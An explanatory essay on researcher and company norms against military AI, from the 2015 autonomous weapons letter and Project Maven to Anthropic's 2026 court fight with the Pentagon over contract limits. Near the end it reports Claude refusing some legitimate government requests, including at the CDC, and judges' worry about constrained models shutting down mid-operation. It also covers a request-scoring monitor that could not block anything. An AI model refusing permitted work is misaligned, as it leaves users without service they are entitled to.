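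In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter aimed at the armies that the British principles had exempted. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". According to the letter, most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons, and in this they resemble chemists and biologists, few of whom want to turn their own science into weapons. The letter has collected more than 34,000 signatures, and about 4,500 of them had come from AI and robotics researchers by 2019.

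The comparison with chemists and biologists is fair for the 1990s but misleading about how they came to reject such weapons. American chemists had once campaigned against the Geneva Protocol, and leading Soviet biologists had lobbied for a larger weapons programme. A profession's distaste for a weapon may therefore follow a legal ban rather than produce one.

The signers also gave a selfish reason. They did not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a backlash against all AI. The British drafters had shared this worry and cited scientists working on genetically modified organisms, whom they thought the public no longer believed. A norm based partly on reputation is likely to hold while the public dislikes weapons work and to weaken if a war makes such work look patriotic.

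In July 2018, researchers and companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signers at the pledge's launch. They included Google DeepMind and its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as well as Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher.

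The pledge was easier to keep than the physicists' boycott of missile defence research in the 1980s. The physicists refused funding that some of them needed, while the AI researchers refused to help build a product that few of them had been asked to build. The pledge also left them free to work on image recognition or navigation for an army. In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* listed Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies with American defence contracts. Of the pledge's signatories, Musk founded xAI, Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Suleyman moved to Microsoft. A defence contract does not by itself break the pledge, but nobody checks whether the work done under it does.

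Computing's professional codes are even weaker. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society, revised its code in 2018. The code tells members to avoid harm, but it lists injury as an example of harm only when the injury is "unjustified", and soldiers generally believe the injuries they inflict are justified. The society can expel a member, but programmers can work without belonging to it.

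### What KAIST promised

On 20 February 2018, KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for defence AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Walsh and colleagues (2018) announced a boycott of the whole university in their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*. They would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

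*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that the boycott became public on 4 April and that Shin issued a statement within a day. He said KAIST did not intend to develop killer robots and would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The 56 signers, from 30 countries, ended the boycott on 9 April.

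The threat to boycott KAIST worked quickly because the signers risked almost nothing by making it, while KAIST could have lost a great deal. A university that wants a high international ranking needs foreign partners, and the signers included some of the best-known people in AI.

Shin gave up little in return, since he denied that KAIST had ever planned such weapons. The university said the centre would work on command and control systems, navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition (Taipei Times, 2018). Toby Walsh, the Australian AI professor who organised the boycott, called the response a success. But he also said he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine (The Korea Times, 2018). Both descriptions could refer to the same work, since an autonomous submarine can carry sensors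 or torpedoes and would need much the same navigation software for either.

The boycott changed how KAIST described the centre. The Korea Times reported that the university removed news of the opening from its website and presented Hanwha Systems as merely an "IT firm".

KAIST has since done much openly military research on autonomy. In 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to help military vehicles navigate rough ground while an enemy jams their signals (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). In July 2025 it agreed to set up another centre with the missile maker LIG Nex1. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation* says the two already worked together on drone swarms, including for surveillance and interception. A week later Hanwha Systems signed an agreement with KAIST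 and others on air-defence AI that would help commanders choose weapons (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*).

KAIST may still have kept its promise, because a person might approve every attack. But the promise does not seem to have reduced the university's military research, and outsiders cannot inspect the software.

The protocol on blinding lasers never banned their development, and engineers went on to build dazzlers. Yet the boycott letter cited blinding lasers as proof that "we can simply decide not to develop" a technology.

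### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. It hired Google and others to help develop software that could detect and identify objects in drone video, which analysts had to watch for hours. When the contract became public in March 2018, Google said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported.

Many employees did not believe the distinction would last. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the work and announce that the company would never build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the later total at about 4,000. Fewer than one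 in twenty of the parent company's roughly 85,000 employees signed, and about a dozen resigned.

Academics wrote a letter in support. Lucy Suchman, who helped draft it, feared that the software would lead to more profiling and guilt by association in American drone strikes, whose legality was already in doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018) adds the practical objection that a company that helps an army with a harmless problem cannot ensure the army won't later adapt the program for killing.

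On 1 June an executive told staff that Google would not seek to renew the contract, which ran until 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. The item on weapons, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Another item ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

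The employees had asked Google to refuse all warfare technology, but Pichai gave them a rule based on the technology's purpose. That rule may not have excluded Maven, because software that recognises vehicles has both civilian and military uses. Google let the contract lapse, so it did not have to decide whether the rule covered Maven.

Pichai also said Google would keep working with armed forces in other ways. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required security approvals. In 2022 Google won a share of the replacement contract.

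#### Who did the work afterwards

The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) gives the usual account, in which Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military and intelligence customers, filled the gap Google left. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who resigned over a different project, thinks this is too simple. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, he points out that Amazon and Microsoft also worked on Maven, and that public records do not show what work they continued to do. The project also used satellite images and social media, so Google's part was smaller than the headlines suggested.

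Maven continued after Google left. It produced the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence for commanders. In a document justifying a purchase from Palantir without competition, the Pentagon said rival systems would need dozens or even hundreds of extra data connections to do what Palantir's could. Google's departure may have helped Palantir gain this advantage, although Palantir was already a capable bidder.

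The project also became harder to examine. According to a Lawfare review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the government has exempted the project from freedom of information requests since shortly after the Google controversy. The timing suggests a connection, but Maven's growing use in real operations would also have been a reason for secrecy. Some of that secrecy has since lifted. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that officials and companies now show the system in promotional videos.

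Maven also went from a pilot project that sorted objects in drone footage to a system that identified possible targets in live video, according to a Carnegie Endowment interview with Manson. The Google employees had predicted something close to this.

Lawfare's review says Maven reportedly supported the capture of Venezuela's president and the war on Iran in the first half of 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

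The protest therefore stopped Google's part of the work and moved it to other companies. It may also have delayed Maven, since Google had some of the world's best computer vision researchers in 2018, but nobody has measured whether it did. Maven still became central to American targeting within eight years.

#### Google removes its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. The list had still been on its website on 30 January (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). When reporters asked for an explanation, a spokesperson sent them a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

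Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on condition that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. He later signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. He and Manyika have since written that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments which share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security (Fortune (2025)).

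If companies in democracies refuse weapons work and companies in China do not, the norm restrains only one side. Szilard reasoned similarly about Germany in 1939. But the argument applies to every weapon a rival might build, so a company can't use it to decide which ones to refuse. Google could have kept a narrower rule, such as one against weapons that attack people without a human decision, and still worked closely with the Pentagon.

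Google's rule lasted six years and eight months. During that time the company held back from some work it could have won. But management changed the rule in a blog post, without needing a change in the law or the agreement of any customer or professional body.

### OpenAI's new policy in 2024

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started with a broader rule than Google's. Until January 2024, its usage policy barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare" as well as for developing weapons. That month, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare". The new policy still barred customers from using the models to harm people or to develop or use weapons.

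OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and mentioned its work with a Pentagon research agency on software security, which the old wording seemed to forbid. The complaint was reasonable, given how broad the ban was.

OpenAI soon went beyond software security. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, to improve systems that detect and shoot down drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI was interpreting its own rule loosely, although it described the work with Anduril as defensive and drones usually have nobody on board.

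In about eighteen months, OpenAI went from refusing all military customers to accepting the largest one. In June 2026 two campaign groups, PAX and Privacy International, concluded that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines" (Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*). That is true of Google's list but too broad for the industry, since OpenAI kept part of its rule and Anthropic entered a dispute with the Pentagon over its contract limits.

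The norm mainly affected which companies did military AI work and when. For several years it kept two of the most capable AI companies away from most weapons work, and the Pentagon bought from companies that had no objection. The norm might have held back military AI more if language models had been as useful to armies in 2018 as they are now, because Palantir and Anduril could not have built such models. By the time the models were good enough, the companies that made them had changed their minds about military work.

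### What researchers say they will work on

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. An overwhelming majority opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military work, and least to logistics software. They also had little trust in national militaries to manage AI in the public interest.

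A 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found milder views among 160 AI professionals in American industry. Most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and more were willing if the project had a humanitarian use. The two surveys' results are compatible because the other survey was about a particular weapon, while this one was mainly about working for the Pentagon.

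People's answers may also differ from what they do when their job is at stake. A small British survey from 2019 found that 16 per cent of AI workers had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. The rate among AI workers is high, but they could easily find another job.

All three surveys are dated, because they came before ChatGPT and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which persuaded many Europeans and Americans that democracies needed better weapons. The field is also much larger now, and many of today's researchers were still at school when the 2018 pledge appeared.

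Researchers can also contribute to work they would refuse if someone described it to them. Kalluri and colleagues (*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, *Nature*, 2025) traced papers from a leading computer vision conference to the patents that cited them. Most of the papers and patents made it easier to track or analyse human bodies and body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that could be used for surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

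Some of the increase came from the field's great growth over those decades, and a patent does not show that anyone built a product. Many authors also wrote about detecting "objects" when the objects included people. Google described its work on Maven as analysing objects in drone footage, and KAIST's centre was to work on recognising and tracking objects. An engineer can honestly describe the task that way without having to ask whether a norm against building AI for harm applies.

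### Belfield's argument about scarce talent

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) tries to explain why protests such as those at KAIST and Google worked. Its first explanation is that AI researchers formed a close community of experts with shared beliefs and aims. They went to the same few conferences, knew officials and executives, and took up the subject while it was new and before anyone else had settled views. Such a group is most persuasive when it is more united than its opponents.

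Belfield's second explanation is the researchers' bargaining power. In 2018 a company that lost its AI specialists could not easily replace them, and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the number of specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Belfield opens with Hassabis's 2019 advice to researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". A company that sells to the public, like Google, also has more to fear from a scandal than one like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients.

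Belfield adds that an American company could start building autonomous weapons only if the government, the company's managers and its employees all agreed. He thought the government and the managers had forgotten about the employees.

He expected universities to train many more specialists, and he thought newcomers who had not started out in the same small community might care less about its norms. Specialists' bargaining power would also fall if companies moved from research to routine engineering. But demand for specialists might grow faster than supply, and he did not predict which effect would be stronger.

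Events at Google suggest that employees have lost much of their power. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, asked the company to end its military contracts. Roughly the same share of Google's workforce had signed the Maven letter, but this time the company did not give way. In April it had dismissed about 50 workers, by the protesters' count, over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, so its employees knew it could manage with fewer of them.

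AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, which further weakens Belfield's second explanation. As the missile defence boycott showed, refusal achieves little when replacements are easy to find. If one willing engineer can supervise software that does the work of ten, a company needs far fewer of them. A protest by thousands of ordinary programmers would probably hurt Google less today than it did in 2018.

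The very best researchers are harder to replace, which is why companies competed for them in 2025 with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. If a few dozen of them left together, they might still change a company's policy, but they are also the people the company has given the most reason to stay.

Models are now the scarcest resource, since only a handful of companies can train the best ones. A company that controls one of these models can prohibit a use for all its customers with a single decision, which no petition could do. This gives executives much of the veto that Belfield attributed to employees. It also makes the norm depend on fewer people, and the veto disappears if anyone can download a model's weights.

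### Rules written with the industry

The United Nations is now trying to write guidelines for companies. At an international summit on military AI in February 2026, its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, though the guidelines were still to come (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a programme to develop voluntary principles with governments, companies and campaigners, and says that taking part involves no commitment.

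The case for involving companies is strong. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that companies make the important design choices long before an army uses a system. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) gives the example of the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. Suppose a developer lets a program label vehicles as military at 70 per cent confidence instead of 95. The program will miss fewer tanks but mark more civilian lorries for attack. An officer who sees only the label may not know that the developer chose the threshold.

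Voluntary guidelines could at least make clear that developers are responsible for justifying their choices about weapons, but they would not forbid much. A company could follow every likely provision on testing and documentation and still sell a weapon that signers of the 2018 pledge promised never to build.

The companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, as Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warned in November 2026 in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*. They argue that formal control, which governments insist they alone will hold, is not enough if officials depend on companies to tell them what is technically possible. Governments have not yet agreed what they want from the UN discussions on military AI, and they are due to take this up in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. A company that arrives with a finished proposal could have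 a large influence then.

UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation among the contributors to its framework. Other contributors have asked it not to publish their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies that sell targeting software are helping to write the guidelines for that software. This worry has a precedent in the psychologists' interrogation rules of 2005, which people with military ties helped to write.

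## Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon, 2026

Google and OpenAI loosened their weapons rules without any government forcing them to. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, kept two limits on how the Pentagon could use them. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

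### What Anthropic allowed and what it barred

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The most detailed public record of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. By January 2026 the company's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

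Anthropic's contract terms always barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The first limit is a version of the human-decision rule. It is narrower than the purpose rule Google adopted in 2018, because it lets an army use Claude to plan an attack as long as a person decides to carry it out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon a different reason for each limit. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and a model could combine them into profiles of everyone in a city.

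The limit on weapons was therefore conditional, like the scientific statements that opposed edited babies "at the current time". A more reliable Claude would remove the main reason for the weapons limit, but would make the surveillance problem worse.

### The January order and the February deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

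Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude can hardly be both too dangerous to keep and essential.

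On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

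Negotiations continued even so. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Michael said that day that he did not expect the lawsuit to lead to a settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

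### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | A longer list, which includes "manipulate" |
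| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defence contractors. Companies that had built Claude into their products for the government began looking for ways to drop it. Hegseth's announcement went further and, read literally, would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised such an order.

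Lin suspended the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime purchasing, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that from then on contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for anything else.

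### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the assessment 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

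The technical case against Anthropic had also shrunk during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses said the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence otherwise. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

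She also held that the 2010 law covers hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before acting. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to use its ordinary purchasing rules to stop buying Claude.

### The ruling in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot use one old version indefinitely, the judges gave little weight to Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" for models already in use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a full account of the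 opinion.

The majority excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later received the government's evidence and asked Hegseth, unsuccessfully, to reconsider. It also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties completely, since the Pentagon would otherwise have had to check every contractor's use of Claude.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

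Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, and it reviewed only one designation, while Lin also considered the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, and the evidence is mixed. Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the majority, although newspapers had already covered the dispute for weeks. But the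 federal housing finance agency also had to give up Claude, which a dispute over a military contract does not explain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

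### Who should set the limits

The government's argument is based on democratic accountability. Congress decides which military acts are lawful, an elected president commands the armed forces, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. A Pentagon spokesman had said before the deadline that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. On that account, the dispute was about who had the authority to decide how the military uses AI, and the Pentagon was not seeking permission for either use.

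The government also worried that Anthropic's limits could disrupt military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's executives told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception, which an officer in combat may not have time to do. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

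Anthropic's case rests on its knowledge of the product. A company that has watched its model fail in testing may know better than a general which tasks the model cannot do safely, and nobody can undo a mistaken killing. Anthropic had applied the same two limits for about two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The company also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

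Neither argument is conclusive. The Pentagon could have tested Claude's reliability for itself, and Anthropic's rule on surveillance replaced Congress's judgement with its own. So few companies can build the best models that a limit they all shared would amount to a national policy nobody had voted for. But the government could easily have bought from another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms. Its case justifies ending the contract, but is a much weaker justification for a ban across the whole government or an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor.

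### Who took Anthropic's place

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it had accepted "all lawful purposes", and its published clause on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI could therefore announce nearly the same limits as Anthropic while leaving the Pentagon to decide what they meant. OpenAI also promised technical safeguards. Amodei, who was not a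 neutral judge of a rival, called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

Employees at the competing companies largely took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to hold to the same two limits. Some later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Lin cited a similar brief from 38 people at major AI companies, who feared that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among experts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. Google and OpenAI still had defence contracts that July. The protesters had less leverage than the staff who opposed Project Maven in 2018, because their employers had just seen the government punish a competitor for refusing.

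The Pentagon could easily sign another supplier, but replacing Claude in systems that already used it was harder, as the six-month phase-out shows. Anthropic's refusal probably delayed the Pentagon somewhat and made extra work for it, but whether the refusal prevented anything is much less clear. Outsiders cannot tell whether the armed forces have used another company's model for autonomous attacks or mass surveillance, because such work would be secret. The suppliers may not know either, if they see as little of their military customers' work as Anthropic did.

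### What Anthropic lost and gained

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The company made these forecasts to win a lawsuit, and Lin's orders blocked the broadest measures.

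The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The rise does show that a company whose product is in great demand can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, at least while a court limits the damage. A small firm that depended on defence contracts might not survive the loss.

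Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defending computer networks, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. At the time, the Pentagon was telling an appeals court that Anthropic's products were a risk to national security.

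The case may have a larger effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A board or executive who wants to limit military uses must now consider the risk of losing far more than one contract. If the Washington ruling stands, future defence secretaries will be able to make the same threat.

### Limits in contracts and limits in models

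A company can limit the use of its model by contract or by training the model to refuse. Anthropic's two bans were contract terms. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon and could not see what users asked Claude to do. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the contract had no inspectors to check compliance, so an officer could have broken the terms without the company finding out.

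The appeals court paid more attention to Claude's training. Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

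A limit trained into a model does not depend on the customer's honesty, and it stays in place when the model runs on a classified network that the company cannot see. But the model has only the information it is given. If an analyst asks it to match two lists of telephone numbers, nothing in the lists may indicate whether the numbers belong to foreign spies or to a million ordinary Americans. An agency could also divide a forbidden project into dozens of tasks that each look harmless.

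Training can also make a model refuse when it should not, and a soldier might discover this only in combat. Testing reduces this risk but cannot cover every situation. A contract clause does not create the risk because it cannot make the software refuse.

Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, training of this kind counts as a possible security threat even if the company means well. A company that wants to keep selling to the Pentagon therefore has a reason to put its limits only in the contract and not train them into the model. The Pentagon can ignore limits in a contract without anyone outside knowing.
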